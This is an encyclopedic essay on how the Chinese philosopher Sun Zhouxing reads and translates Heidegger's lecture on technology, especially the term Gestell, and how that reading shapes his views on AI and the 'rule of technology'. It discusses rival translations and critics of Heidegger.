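# Sun Zhouxing's Reading of Heidegger on Technology and Its Place in Sun's Views on AI

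## Sun Zhouxing and Heidegger's argument about technology

Sun Zhouxing (孙周兴) is a Chinese philosopher and a leading translator of Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), the German philosopher whose lifelong subject was the meaning of being. Sun has also translated Friedrich Nietzsche, and now often speaks in public about artificial intelligence. He came to AI through Heidegger's account of modern technology, which treats technology more as a way the world appears to people than as a collection of machines.

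According to VIAF's international library record *Also sprach Zarathustra*, Sun was born in 1963 and his Chinese version of that book by Nietzsche dates from 2009. He is also chief editor of a 30-volume Chinese edition of Heidegger and a 14-volume edition of Nietzsche. According to 苏 (2026), in *来自哲学与艺术的思考*, an interview with Sun for the business outlet Yicai, nobody who studies either philosopher in Chinese can avoid the "Sun versions". Chinese readers therefore largely read Heidegger in vocabulary that Sun chose, some of which he has since changed. His translation of Heidegger's *On the Way to Language* came out in Taiwan in 1993, and the blogger le14nov (2026) reproduces several pages of it in *Excerpt：馬丁．海德格（Martin Heidegger）的《走向語言之途》*. Those pages translate *Ereignis*, Heidegger's late word for the event in which human beings and being come to belong to each other, as 居有事件, with the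 German in brackets. Sun's established translation today is 本有, roughly "original having". Without the German, a reader could hardly guess that the two terms mean the same concept. Sun has also revised his word for Gestell, the central term of the technology lecture.

In early 2021, Xinmin Weekly (2021) still introduced Sun as a distinguished professor at Tongji University in Shanghai. By September 2022, Zhejiang University listed him as a professor in its School of Philosophy, working on German philosophy, the philosophy of art and the philosophy of technology. He now directs the university's library and its institute for the "philosophy of the future", according to *孙周兴：什么是AI最后的剩余* (孙, 李 and 王奚, 2026), a notice of one of his lectures on AI.

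Sun calls his own project the philosophy of the future, and Wang and Wang (2026), in *Interpreting Heidegger in China*, trace it back to his work on Heidegger. They distinguish two Chinese approaches. Zhang Xianglong compared Heidegger with Daoist and then Confucian thought, while Sun started from what he sees as the crisis of the modern world, which consists of nihilism (the loss of any binding values) and the dominance of technology. Wang and Wang add that translating Heidegger's two-volume *Nietzsche* shaped Sun's picture of Heidegger as a philosopher of existence, since Heidegger there divides Western metaphysics into one line that centres on essence and another that centres on existence. Their high opinion of Sun should be treated with some caution, because Hongjian Wang works in Sun's own school at Zhejiang, according to the author's note in Wang (2025), *Martin Heidegger. Perspectives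 on the Interpretation of his Thinking*. Their description of Sun's starting point is still useful, because it explains why one lecture by Heidegger matters so much here.

### A correct definition that falls short

On 1 December 1949 Heidegger gave four lectures to the Club of Bremen, an audience of businessmen. Babich lists them in *Constellating Technology* as "The Thing", "Das Ge-Stell", "The Danger" and "The Turn". In a preface to *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger explains that he expanded "Das Ge-Stell" into the title lecture, which he delivered in 1953 in a series on the arts in the technological age. That lecture opens his 1954 volume of essays. Heidegger had joined the Nazi party in 1933, and after the war he did not teach at Freiburg again until 1951.

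Heidegger begins *The Question Concerning Technology* with two everyday definitions of technology, as a means to an end and as a human activity. He grants that both are correct, for a jet aircraft or a radar station as much as for a weather vane. They also belong together, since humans set ends and find the means to them. But Heidegger argues that a statement can be correct about a thing and still miss its essence, which is what makes it the thing it is. The essence of technology is not itself something technological, just as what makes every tree a tree is not itself another tree.

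If technology is only a means, as this definition holds, the only question left is how to handle it properly, and the more it seems to slip out of control, the more urgently people want to master it. Heidegger thinks that regarding technology as neutral is worst of all, because that view blinds people to its essence.

Heidegger then asks what a means is. A means brings something about, so it is a cause, and philosophers since Aristotle have counted four kinds of cause. In his example of a silver chalice, the four are the silver, the shape of a chalice, the religious rite the chalice is for, and the silversmith. He claims that the Greeks thought the chalice owed its existence to all four, whereas a modern reader will take the smith to be the real cause and the other three to be conditions. On this view, the smith's part is to consider the other three and gather them together. Jointly, the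 four let something come into presence that was not there before. The Greeks called this bringing-forth *poiesis*. It covers handicraft, poetry and also nature, since a blossom that opens comes forth too, though out of itself and not through a craftsman.

For Heidegger, technology is a way of revealing, in which something comes out of concealment into view. He finds this idea in *aletheia*, the Greek word for truth, which he understands as unconcealment. He supports his claim about technology from the word's root, *techne*, which the Greeks used for a kind of knowing. A shipbuilder has the finished ship in view beforehand, and that view determines how timber and shape come together. Much of this argument relies on Heidegger's readings of Greek words, which are open to dispute. The philosophical claim can be defended without them, because nobody can make anything without first taking things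 *as* something, such as the oak as a future keel. Thomson, in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, restates the point in more current language by calling technology a historical mode of disclosure, meaning a way in which things become intelligible in a given age.

### The windmill and the power plant on the Rhine

Heidegger himself raises the objection that this account may fit a silversmith's work but not a turbine. He answers that modern technology also reveals, but by "challenging" nature, which appears in it as something required to supply energy that people can extract and store.

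He then compares an old windmill with a hydroelectric plant in the Rhine. The windmill's sails depend entirely on the wind blowing, and the mill does not unlock energy from the air in order to store it. In the hydroelectric plant, the current supplies pressure that turns turbines, the turbines drive machines that generate electricity, and a long-distance network stands ready to dispatch it. Each link, now including the river, counts only for what it passes to the next. An old wooden bridge joined the two banks for hundreds of years and left the Rhine as it was. Heidegger describes the river as dammed into the power plant, rather than the plant as built into the river, because what the Rhine now *is*, a supplier of water power, follows from what the power station is. He contrasts this with the Rhine in a hymn by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin. To the objection that the river is still there in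 the landscape, he replies that it is there for tour groups sent by the vacation industry to look at it.

Mining and farming follow the same pattern. Peasants once entrusted their seed to the forces of growth and watched over it, but agriculture has become a mechanised food industry. Miners stockpile coal so that the sun's warmth stored in it is on call to make steam and keep a factory running. Heidegger describes this pattern as unlocking, transforming, storing, distributing and switching about.

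CriticaLink's *Heidegger*, an online study guide, is half right to call this in a sense an ecological argument, about a technology that exploits and exhausts the planet. Heidegger plainly dislikes what has happened to the Rhine, but his point concerns what the river counts as, so a dam that harmed no fish and never ran short of water would serve his example just as well. The dam belongs to a network that treats every source as interchangeable supply, and the old mills did not. Storage alone doesn't explain the contrast, because millers dammed ponds long before electricity so that they could run a wheel when they needed it. A modern wind turbine belongs with the dam because it is part of such a network, although it has to wait for wind as an old windmill did. Babich draws the line in much the same place, contrasting a sawhorse, which has no particular tie to the saw or the plank and can hold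 up a dinner table instead, with a power drill, which is useless without an electricity supply even if it is cordless.

### Standing-reserve and Gestell

Heidegger calls things that people order up in this way standing-reserve (*Bestand*), meaning stock that stands by for further use. An airliner on the runway looks like an object that stands over against the person looking at it, but in its technological role it is there only to guarantee the possibility of transport, and every part of it must be ready for take-off. The term therefore describes how things are present at all under this way of revealing, which is more than "inventory" conveys. They have stopped being objects in the old sense of things whose character might resist the observer.

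People do the ordering, but Heidegger adds that they do not control how things show themselves in the first place. Plato was responding to something that addressed him when he saw reality in the light of Ideas; he did not make it appear that way. Likewise, an engineer who sees a valley as so many megawatts has not invented that way of seeing. People are subject to the demand before nature is. Heidegger points to the phrase "human resources", to talk of the supply of patients for a clinic, and to a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather did. The timber industry now commands this forester, whether he knows it or not, because paper mills need cellulose, newspapers and magazines need paper, and these publications in turn keep public opinion available on demand.

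Heidegger names the demand as a whole with an ordinary German word, *Gestell*, which means a rack or frame, such as a bookrack, and can also mean a skeleton. He often writes it *Ge-stell* to bring out its two parts. The prefix *Ge-* indicates a gathering, as in *Gebirg*, a mountain range. The verb *stellen* means to set or place, and is the root of a family of German verbs for ordering, representing, producing and securing. *Gestell* is therefore the gathered demand that sets people to reveal everything real as standing-reserve. The usual English translation is "enframing". Babich also offers "the set-up", which aptly hints at a trap.

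Gestell is the way of revealing within which machines such as turbines make sense. It is not a machine, the sum of all machines, or the general class to which turbines and radio transmitters belong. Nor did it arrive with the machines. Heidegger rejects the view that technology is applied science, even though physics began in the seventeenth century and power machinery only in the later eighteenth. He reverses the order because physics already set nature up, in pure theory, as a system of forces that one can calculate in advance. In this respect, he calls physics the herald of Gestell. However abstract physics becomes, he says, it can never give up the requirement that nature remain "orderable as a system of information". Of all the remarks in the 1953 lecture, this one applies most directly to digital technology.

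### Why destining is not compulsion

For Heidegger, people do not control how things show themselves, but they can do more than go along. This is the hardest part of the lecture. His word for the sending that starts people on a way of revealing is "destining" (*Geschick*, from *schicken*, to send). The bringing-forth of the Greeks was one destining, and Gestell is another. He writes that a destining holds complete sway over human beings but is "never a fate that compels".

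His reason lies in what he means by freedom, which is standing in the open, where things can show themselves, rather than the power of the will to do as it likes. A destining opens that space and settles how things appear, but it leaves open what people do about them and whether anyone notices that they appear in this way and not in another. Heidegger plays on two German words to say that a person can be a *Hörender*, one who listens, without being a *Höriger*, one who simply obeys. He separates his view from the common saying that technology is the fate of our age, where fate means an unalterable course. He thinks people who push on blindly with technology and people who curse it as the devil's work are under the same compulsion, while those who see Gestell as one way of revealing are already in a freer relation to it.

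This freedom is limited. Heidegger also says that human activity can never directly counter the danger, and his lecture gives no way to tell a society that has understood Gestell from one that has not. Still, the distinction matters for anyone who argues from Heidegger to AI. A destining concerns how things show themselves, and no forecast about machines follows from it. Sun tells 苏 that AI is bound to surpass human beings unless people decide to stop it, so he needs other grounds both for the inevitability and for his confidence that a decision could stop it.

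### The danger, the saving power and art

Heidegger calls every destining dangerous because people can always misread what shows itself, and he calls Gestell, rather than lethal machines, the supreme danger. One threat is to human beings themselves. When they no longer encounter anything even as an object and do nothing but order standing-reserve, they come to the brink of having to count as standing-reserve too. He chooses the words "the brink" carefully, since earlier in the lecture he insists that humans never become *mere* standing-reserve, because they take part in the ordering. Meanwhile, the same people pose as lords of the earth and believe that they encounter only their own products everywhere, when in fact they nowhere encounter their own essence.

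The other threat is to revealing. Ordering drives out every other way things could show themselves, above all bringing-forth, and hides the fact that it is only one way among others. A person who sees the Rhine as water power does not feel that anything is missing. Heidegger (1977), *The Turning*, the English version of the last Bremen lecture, describes this disguise as the most dangerous thing about the danger, since technology keeps looking like a means in human hands when human beings are in fact called on to serve Gestell. The everyday definition of technology as a means, with which the 1953 lecture began, is therefore part of the problem.

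At this point Heidegger quotes two lines of Hölderlin, which say that where danger is, "the saving power" grows too. He explains that to save a thing is to bring it home into its essence, which is more than snatching it from ruin. His argument depends on the word "essence" (*Wesen*), which he hears as a verb close to *währen* (to endure), and from there he moves to *gewähren* (to grant). Gestell, he concludes, endures as something granted. Even this way of revealing needs human beings, because without them nothing would show itself as anything. So Gestell, which threatens to reduce them to stock, can also make them aware that they are the ones who keep watch over how things come to light. A reader unmoved by the German wordplay will find this step weaker than the analysis of the Rhine. Heidegger himself claims little for it. He says that looking into the danger does not yet save anyone, but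 that people can foster the saving power "here and now and in little things".

Heidegger turns to art at the end because the Greeks also called it *techne*. He argues that reflection on technology needs a realm that is akin to technology's essence yet fundamentally different from it, and that art is such a realm. Art also reveals, but it does so by bringing forth rather than by challenging. He does not mean art as a branch of culture or as something to enjoy. No one can tell whether art can still do what it did in Greece.

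Sun has acted on that possibility. In 2018 he and Tang Chunshan, chairman of the Shanghai biotechnology incubator ATLATL, founded an art space inside the incubator called 本有, Sun's word for *Ereignis*.

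## How Sun translates Gestell into Chinese

Sun first translated Gestell as 座架 (*zuojia*), which looks like the name of an object, and later replaced it with 集置 (*jizhi*), which looks like the name of an activity. Heidegger wants his readers to hear both senses in Gestell, but neither Chinese word quite conveys both.

### A rack with a verb inside it

German speakers know the word *Gestell* from bookcases and spectacle frames. It was also once common in workshops and on farms for a stand or support, and until the second half of the twentieth century people in southern Germany used *Gstell* for machines such as a circular saw. Heidegger admits that his own use of the word seems eerie and arbitrary. He defends it by pointing to Plato, who took *eidos*, the everyday Greek word for a thing's outward look, and used it to name what no eye can ever see. Heidegger calls his own use of *Gestell* "almost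 harmless" by comparison, but this defence only works if the word has an everyday meaning to depart from.

Besides the mountain range, Heidegger's example for the gathering prefix *Ge-* is *Gemüt* (disposition), which he takes to gather the various ways people feel. Kisiel, in *How Heidegger Resolved the Tension between Technological Globalization and Indigenous Localization*, translates Heidegger's own gloss on *Gestell* as "the collective unity of all modes of setting in place, positioning, positing". One of these modes, older than modern technology, is setting up a statue in a temple precinct, which lets something come forth and makes no demand on it. Heidegger wants *stellen* (to set or place) to recall this older sense, so *Gestell*, his name for the essence of modern technology, still contains a trace of the bringing-forth that modern technology drives out.

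No English translation has kept all of this. Lovitt, in *GESTELL*, a translator's note to the lecture, explains that the prefix in "Enframing" should suggest activity and warns readers not to imagine a framework. Dahlstrom, in *Im-position*, points out that "enframing" echoes the everyday sense of a shelf or scaffold but loses the play on *stellen*, while "positionality" keeps the wordplay but loses the everyday sense. Dahlstrom's own choice, "im-position", also loses the everyday sense. Kisiel rejects "enframing" outright and proposes "syn-thetic com-posit[ion]ing", which is exact but very hard to pronounce.

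### 座架 and 集置 in the same sentence

In 座架, 座 means a seat or base and 架 means a rack or frame. Together they suggest the stand under a machine, or a chassis. 架 can also be a verb, as in putting up a bridge, but readers will take it as part of a noun here. In 集置, 集 means to gather or collect, and 置 means to put, place or set up.

The difference shows in the sentence where Heidegger introduces the term. He gives the name *Ge-stell* to the challenging claim that gathers people to order whatever shows itself as standing-reserve. A Chinese reader who finds 座架 at the end of that sentence is jolted, much as a German reader is by *Ge-stell*, because the word for a piece of equipment now names a demand. Heidegger then turns to the everyday bookrack and skeleton. Here 座架 has an advantage that no English version has had, because the Chinese words for bookrack (书架), skeleton (骨架) and even spectacle frame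 (眼镜架) happen to share the character 架.

But the word 座架 doesn't suggest gathering anyone or setting anything in place, so the reader has to take the definition on trust. Heidegger soon lists rods, pistons and chassis among the things that belong to technology but do not make up Gestell, so a reader who has pictured a chassis must start again. The same problem arises in longer texts, such as Michael Eldred's *资本与技术* ("Capital and Technology"), an essay on Marx and Heidegger that Li Jun translated into Chinese using 座架 throughout. Eldred quotes a letter in which Heidegger denies that the history of being is a simple succession, with Gestell at one time and "world and thing" at another. In Li Jun's translation of this sentence, 座架 is the counterpart of 物 ("thing"), although 座架 itself looks like the name of a thing.

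With 集置, the same definition is almost self-explanatory. The natural Chinese verb for "gathers" is 聚集, so 集 appears in both the description and the name, and 置 supplies the setting. The next paragraph of the lecture is harder to translate, because Heidegger remarks there that Gestell ordinarily means a bookrack, and 集置 has no ordinary meaning. A translator has to print the German or add a note to make sense of the remark. The comparison with Plato also loses its point, since Plato took over a common word and 集置 is a coinage. Spoken aloud, 集置 differs by a single tone from 机制, "mechanism", a confusion that a lecturer on Heidegger would especially want to avoid.

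Readers also may not take 集置 to mean an activity. Chinese verbs can serve as nouns without changing form, and 装置, an everyday word for a device, combines "install" with the same 置. A reader who doesn't know the definition of 集置 could easily imagine a large installation.

### Sun's reasons, and the parallel with Ereignis

No explanation by Sun of the change is available, nor is a firm date for it, so his reasons can only be inferred from the words. Scholars in Taiwan were using 集置 by 2017. The passage about the chassis would be reason enough to drop 座架, because that translation suggests the picture Heidegger excludes. Another likely reason is the tie between Gestell and *Ereignis*. Kisiel quotes Heidegger's description of Gestell as "the photographic negative" of *Ereignis*, and as a prelude to it. Since *Ereignis* names an event, its negative should also name something that happens, rather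 than a machine stand.

Sun regards such translation choices as philosophical. Sun's German lecture *Sein und Transzendenz*, on the difference between European and Chinese philosophy, begins with the Chinese debates over how to translate Western concepts. The fiercest debate was over *Sein*, Heidegger's "being", and Sun thinks the questions it raised deserve further discussion.

Sun's two translations of *Ereignis* offer some indirect evidence about how he translates Gestell. In ordinary German, *Ereignis* means "event". Sun's earlier translation, 居有事件, combines 居有, made up of "dwell" or "occupy" and "have", with 事件, the normal Chinese word for an event. He also uses 居有 as a verb in the pages that le14nov reproduces, where he describes the difference between world and things as 自行居有, roughly "appropriating of itself". His later translation, 本有, drops the word for "event". Its first character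 means "root", "original" or "own", which brings the translation closer to *eigen*, the German word for "own" that Heidegger hears in *Ereignis*.

Sun's new translation of *Gestell* expresses an activity, but his new translation of *Ereignis* no longer explicitly mentions an event, so he has not moved steadily from things to happenings. In both cases, he gave up the everyday meaning of the German word to bring out the root that Heidegger hears in it. This is reasonable for readers who study Heidegger closely alongside the German, but it suits newspaper readers less well, since 座架 at least calls up an image for them.

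Other scholars have not uniformly adopted Sun's terms. In *關於《哲學論稿》幾個關鍵概念的翻譯與理解*, a conference outline on translating Heidegger's *Contributions to Philosophy*, Ding Yun lists 本有, the plain 事件 and two longer renderings of *Ereignis*, and adds suggestions such as 自成, "self-completing". According to Wang and Wang, Zhang Xianglong rendered *Ereignis* as 構成境域, roughly a "constituting horizon", which fits his interest in how meaning arises from a situation. Li Jun's version of Eldred's essay uses both 本有 and 本成 for *Ereignis*, and the older 座架 for Gestell. Sun's revisions have therefore not established a new standard vocabulary, and readers may find his older and newer terms on the same page.

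### Wang Qingjie's third version

In *The Danger and Salvation of Ge-stell*, Wang Qingjie (2025) translates Gestell as 集-置架, a more recent rendering meant to keep what each of Sun's words loses. Wang, who teaches at the universities of Macau and Jilin, translated *Being and Time* into Chinese with Chen Jiaying. Wang too often coins new terms, and the title of his conference paper *從“親臨存在”(Dasein)到“自在起來”(Ereignis)* contains new translations of two of Heidegger's key words.

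In 集-置架, the hyphen falls where it does in Heidegger's *Ge-stell*. 集 stands for the gathering prefix, 置 for *stellen*, and 架 restores the meaning "rack". The match is imperfect, because the whole German word means "rack", while in Chinese only the second half, 置架, carries that meaning. Still, the remark about bookracks makes sense again with this version, and the name still recalls the definition. The term looks clumsy in Chinese, where words do not normally have hyphens, although Heidegger's hyphen looked odd in German too.

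Wang Qingjie extends the pattern to related terms. He translates *bestellen* (to order) as 订制/置, giving two endings that are pronounced the same, 制 (to make) and 置 (to set). 订制 is an ordinary word for having something made to order, while 置 links the term to Gestell. Standing-reserve becomes 存置品, roughly "goods put in store", whereas the rendering 持存物 means a thing that persists or is kept. 存置品 makes the Chinese more regular than the German, since *Bestand* comes from the verb for standing and does not contain *stellen*. Wang's terms make it easy to see that these concepts form one family, perhaps easier than it is in Heidegger's German.

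These choices suit the paper's argument, because if the other concepts depend on Gestell, it makes sense to build the terms for them from parts of its translation. Wang Qingjie follows the train of thought in the 1953 lecture and relates Gestell to the whole course of Western metaphysics and to Heidegger's idea of truth as unconcealment. He holds that nobody can properly understand bringing-forth, challenging, ordering, standing-reserve, the danger or the saving power until the essence of Gestell is clear. Heidegger introduces ordering and standing-reserve first and arrives at Gestell through them, so Wang's view implies that readers should reread the lecture in reverse, starting from Gestell.

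Wang Qingjie also mentions large language models, the AI systems behind current chatbots. He suggests that examining their philosophical significance through Gestell may show where philosophy should go next. This suggestion does not depend on his Chinese translation of the term, since it also appears in the English abstract with the usual "enframing".

### Does the word decide anything about AI?

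A frame (座架) sounds like something people could step out of or replace. A gathering (集置) that includes the people who do the ordering sounds harder to escape, because nobody is outside it to turn it off. On this reasoning, 集置 would contain a warning about AI that 座架 lacks, namely that shutting down the machines would not end the condition that gave rise to them.

Heidegger holds something close to this. He argues that human beings already stand within Gestell and can never enter into a relation with it only afterwards. But he reached that view using a German word for a rack, so the image of a rack cannot have kept him from it. Such images are not reliable guides in any case, since a skeleton is also a frame and a person cannot step out of it, while a gathering can break up. The term 集置 also contains no reference to people, so a reader learns only from the definition that they are among what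 is gathered.

Kisiel shows how easily a translator's choice of word can suggest conclusions before the argument supports them. He translates Gestell as "com-positing", then finds it prefigured in the Global Positioning System and in computer logic, where 1 is a "posit" and 0 a "non-posit". The satellite system comes to mind partly because its English name contains "posit". Digital networks may well belong under Gestell, but Kisiel makes a better case for that when he observes that information has become the most globalised standing-reserve, which would be just as plausible in any language.

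The argument about switching off cannot rely on the choice of word, but it partly holds without it. Suppose a government closed every data centre. Publishers, engineers and officials could still regard all human writing as data in store for some later system. The closure would also need inventories, inspections and controls, and Heidegger counts regulating and securing among the chief features of modern technology. In that sense, switching off AI would leave Gestell in place. It doesn't follow that the government couldn't switch AI off. Sun's remark to 苏 about a decision to stop AI concerns machines, and it is equally compatible with either translation, 集置 or 座架.

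Gestell cannot be switched off, but that does not make it permanent. Dahlstrom stresses that for Heidegger the essence of modern technology is a legacy, something that comes to be and passes away. Kisiel quotes a passage in which Gestell may give way to *Ereignis*, though human beings could never bring this about alone. Kisiel reads Heidegger as advising people to drive technology to its extreme, so that they experience the danger fully, and to reflect on its essence meanwhile, rather than try to halt or master it. This advice is alarming when applied to AI, and it fits poorly with the lecture's modest hopes for the saving power.

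## From the end of metaphysics to a worldwide rule of technology

Heidegger looks for the history of Gestell in philosophy rather than in the making of tools. He traces modern technology back to metaphysics, by which he means the Western tradition since Plato that explains beings by a ground and overlooks the question of being itself. Sun accepts the outline of this history and concludes that technology now determines how people live more than politics or tradition does. He calls this condition the rule of technology (技术统治).

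In outline, the argument is that metaphysics looks for grounds, which prepares people to treat things as calculable. Science and technology then carry out the calculation so thoroughly that they leave no task for philosophy in the old sense, and cybernetics replaces it. Meanwhile, the highest values that metaphysics supported lose their authority, which Nietzsche called nihilism. On this account, technology is the only power that everyone still acknowledges, in China as much as in Europe.

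The early steps of the argument come from Heidegger. Sun holds that metaphysics has ended, that nihilism and technology make up the modern crisis, and that humanity has entered a technological age. The links between these claims are partly reconstructed from Heidegger's and Sun's texts.

### Why looking for grounds leads to calculation

Plato explained things through the Ideas, and medieval thinkers explained them through a creator God. Descartes accepted as certain only what a thinking subject can represent clearly to itself. Michailowski's *In der Welt der selbstfahrenden Autos* describes corresponding stages in how nature appeared, as ordered growth to the Greeks, as God's creation to Christians, and as material for the will to power in the age of technology.

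Heidegger explains the step to calculation most clearly in his lectures on *The Principle of Reason* (1955–56). Leibniz's principle states that nothing is without a reason, and Heidegger reads it as a demand that someone supply a sufficient reason for everything. An engineer who can give the reason for every change in a reservoir's level can also schedule the turbines, so explaining a river fully already goes partway toward making it standing-reserve.

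In a book extract on the publisher Urbanomic's website, Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology from Hong Kong, writes that Heidegger treats Gestell as a necessary consequence of Western metaphysics. Heidegger was more careful in his 1962 lecture *Time and Being*, where he says that the sequence of epochs is neither accidental nor calculable as necessary.

Sun takes an example from the sociologist Georg Simmel that is simpler than Heidegger's history of philosophy. Gold coins stood in for goods, paper money for gold, and online payments and virtual currencies now stand in for paper money. According to Xinmin Weekly, Sun concludes that money has in this way put a number on every value. But the example also suggests that merchants and bankers did as much as any metaphysician to make the world calculable.

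An essay published by The Paper (2026), *AI危机的启发*, makes this point against Heidegger. It argues that he leaves out capital, alienated labour and the social relations of machine production, and replaces them with a "history of being" whose terms are so empty that readers can put anything into them. Heidegger could answer that he is asking how a forest can appear as a resource at all, and that people must see it as one before anyone can sell it. This clarifies his claim, but it doesn't show that people came to see forests that way through philosophy rather than trade.

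Sun is less exposed to this objection. In *马克思的技术批判与未来社会*, Sun (2019) presents Marx as a pioneer of the philosophy of technology and argues that Marx's critique of alienated labour is essentially connected to his critique of technology. Sun can therefore include capital in his account. But if he does, metaphysics becomes one cause among several, and the end of metaphysics explains less about the present.

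### Cybernetics takes philosophy's place

Heidegger uses the "end" of philosophy to mean its completion. In his 1964 lecture "The End of Philosophy and the Task of Thinking", he argues that philosophy has reached this completion as fields that once belonged to it, such as psychology and logic, have become independent sciences. *For a Planetary Thinking* (Hui, 2020) quotes his description of the result as "the beginning of the world-civilization based upon Western European thinking". When two journalists from *Der Spiegel* asked Heidegger in 1966 what was now taking philosophy's place, he answered "cybernetics".

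The mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the name "cybernetics" in 1948 for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Cybernetics describes a thermostat, a nervous system and an economy in the same terms, as systems that take in information and adjust their behavior. Metaphysics had also tried to describe everything that exists in one set of terms, which is why Heidegger could regard cybernetics as its successor. Cybernetics lost most of its standing as a separate discipline within a few decades, but this hardly weakens Heidegger's point, since its ideas passed into computing and control engineering, where few people now notice them.

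Sun told 苏 that digital civilisation began in 1948 with Wiener's *Cybernetics* and Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, which expressed information in binary form. He doesn't mention Heidegger there, so the connection with the *Spiegel* interview is an inference, though an easy one for a reader of Heidegger. To show the extent of the change, Sun says, without naming a source, that people spent 0.01% of their time online in 1981 and more than 60% in 2024. Sixty per cent of a whole day is over fourteen hours, so he must mean a narrower share of people's time.

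*The Philosophy of the Anthropocene* also discusses Henry Kissinger's 2018 article "How the Enlightenment Ends". Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, worried that AI might produce unintended results, change human thinking and values, and reach its goals without being able to explain how. In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, Hui (2019) restates Kissinger's main idea as the claim that technology is superseding the philosophy it grew out of. This is close to what Heidegger said about cybernetics, although Kissinger responds by asking for a new philosophy.

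Like Heidegger, Sun wants a new kind of thinking after the end of metaphysics, but he gives it a different task. Heidegger expected this thinking only to prepare people for a possibility, and he said that it could not predict the future. Sun still calls it "philosophy" and makes the future its subject. Hui doubts that anyone has escaped the old tradition so easily. In Hui's view, technology completes a metaphysical project that began in antiquity, and people remain bound by that project after its completion.

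### Does one essence cover every technology?

Heidegger's history treats all modern technology as having a single essence. The American philosophers Don Ihde and Andrew Feenberg object that dams, telephones and ultrasound scanners have too little in common to share one. *Heidegger on Freedom and Technology* (Li and Hu, 2025) lists this camp's main objections: that Heidegger's approach is too abstract, that his view of modern technology is dystopian, and that his account fits the actual history of technology badly.

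In *海德格尔是技术本质论者吗？*, Zhu Haibin (2019) defends Heidegger by distinguishing three levels. An essence in the usual sense is a universal, such as what all trees share. To abstract it, people need things that stay present long enough to compare. Those things depend on an ongoing process by which they become what they are, and Heidegger locates essence in this process. When Ihde points out that devices differ, he is therefore attacking a claim about universals that Heidegger never made. Zhu calls Heidegger's position "meta-essentialism".

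The defence works, but it also prevents devices from counting as evidence for Heidegger's claim. If, as Zhu says, the claim has nothing to do with whether all devices express the same essence, then no device can count against it, and the power plant on the Rhine can only illustrate it. Sun needs something stronger, because the rule of technology is a claim about what technologies do to people's lives, and the details of particular technologies matter to that claim. Feenberg likes to cite Minitel, a network of home terminals that the French telephone authority introduced in the 1980s to distribute information and that users turned into a way of chatting with strangers. A Heideggerian can reply that the chat still ran on a network that held everything ready on demand, but the users nevertheless changed what the technology did to their lives.

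Li and Hu think this debate has stalled because each side understands the difference between being and beings in its own way. At one point the two sides argued over whether a few favorable remarks by Heidegger about modern technology proved anything. Feenberg said one instance does not make a rule, while Thomson thought one was enough to show that Heidegger did not reject all modern technology. Li and Hu suggest starting from freedom, which both sides care about. People are always within a horizon, a background understanding that lets things make sense. A student who uses AI to write a paper must already understand computers, keyboards and networks. But no horizon is final, so others remain possible.

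This reading makes room for resistance, which Sun needs. But Li and Hu also say that people can freely choose their horizon. That gives people more control than Heidegger would allow, since he denies that they decide how things show themselves.

### Nihilism and the power that remains

Nietzsche described the history of metaphysics as the story of how the "true world" became a fable. Wang Min'an, in *尼采如何对待启蒙？*, explains that at the first stage, Plato's, wise and virtuous people can live in the true world here and now. In Nietzsche's later stages, Christianity postpones it to an afterlife, Kant makes it unknowable, and people finally drop it as useless. *超人的影子？*, a 2020 essay in the newspaper Wenhui Bao, describes the choice Nietzsche's Zarathustra sees after the death of God. Human beings can become the overman, who creates new values, or the last man, who wants only comfort.

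Heidegger connects the end of metaphysics to the power of technology in his lectures on Nietzsche, which Sun translated. He reads the will to power as a will that seeks its own increase and treats values as means to that end. Once nothing stands above this will, the only measure left is how much more it can do, and technology is very good at increasing that. Someone who rejects this reading of Nietzsche can accept nihilism and still ask why technology, rather than religion or the nation, should fill the gap.

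Wang and Wang call nihilism and the dominance of technology interrelated, which leaves open whether one causes the other. In *走向宇宙与安居大地* (2024), Wu Guosheng, a historian of science at Tsinghua University, instead traces nihilism to a human-centred view of the world that came out of late medieval theology. He finds the same view behind the wish to leave Earth for space. Sun and Wu discussed that wish in a public lecture, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Rupture and Reconstruction*.

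In *社会生产的自动化及其后果*, Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun (2026) nearly reverse the order. They argue that automation has spread from making goods to making meaning, and that this leads to a "transparent nihilism". On their account, technology both produces the emptiness and fills it. Sun could accept this and say that technology and the emptiness reinforce each other, but he could no longer say that the collapse of values came first.

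There is good evidence that people everywhere acknowledge technology. Hong Tao, in *生命，还是生命的技术—权力化？*, observes that twentieth-century Chinese people generally revered science and technology, as did people of opposed ideologies around the world, which makes science and technology a "super-ideology". But other loyalties have not necessarily faded. Hui points out that economic growth and military expansion strengthen nationalism, and governments often want advanced technology for the nation's sake. The old values may be weaker than they once were, but some still influence what people do.

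### Sun's evidence for a technological age

Sun develops his diagnosis in a trilogy: *The Prelude to Philosophy of the Future*, *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene* (2020) and *The Reasons for an Active Life* (2024). The middle book consists of twelve lectures on "Technology and the Future", based on talks he gave around the country and revised during the pandemic.

The Anthropocene is the proposed geological epoch in which human activity marks the whole Earth. Sun notes that the Russian geologist Aleksei Pavlov suggested such an epoch as early as 1922, and lists six kinds of evidence for it:

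- radioactive elements from nuclear weapons, power stations and waste
- carbon dioxide from fossil fuels
- huge quantities of concrete, plastic and aluminium
- the reshaping of the Earth's surface since industrialisation
- nitrogen from fertilisers
- the greenhouse effect

The list resembles what geologists discuss, except that it counts carbon dioxide and its main consequence separately. In March 2024 the International Union of Geological Sciences confirmed a vote against recognising the Anthropocene as a formal epoch. This matters little to Sun, who said in 2020 that technology and the future had become an urgent question whichever epoch we live in. Zwier and Blok (2017), in *Saving Earth*, connect the Anthropocene and technology in a similar way, arguing that the Anthropocene makes philosophers more alert to the ontological side of technology.

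The evidence shows how much people have changed the planet through technology, but not that technology rules them. People fully in control of their machines could leave the same plastic in the rocks. Hui's example of food delivery is better evidence that technology rules people. Riders take risks in traffic because an app will penalise them for a late delivery, and they worry more about damaging their bicycles than injuring themselves. No parliament or tradition requires them to live like this. However, a company set the penalties to make money, which is consistent with the argument in The Paper's essay.

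Wu disputes the idea that technology rules independently. At a book launch covered by Shen Jiequn (2026) for China Youth Daily, he said that technology does not develop apart from people, and that human activity and social conditions always influence AI. He called himself cautiously optimistic. Sun can grant nearly all of this. A market also consists entirely of human decisions, yet it produces prices that no buyer or seller chose. Technology could plausibly rule in this sense, as a pattern that no individual directs. But a market can have regulators, so this version of the claim gives no reason to think that the pattern is beyond political control.

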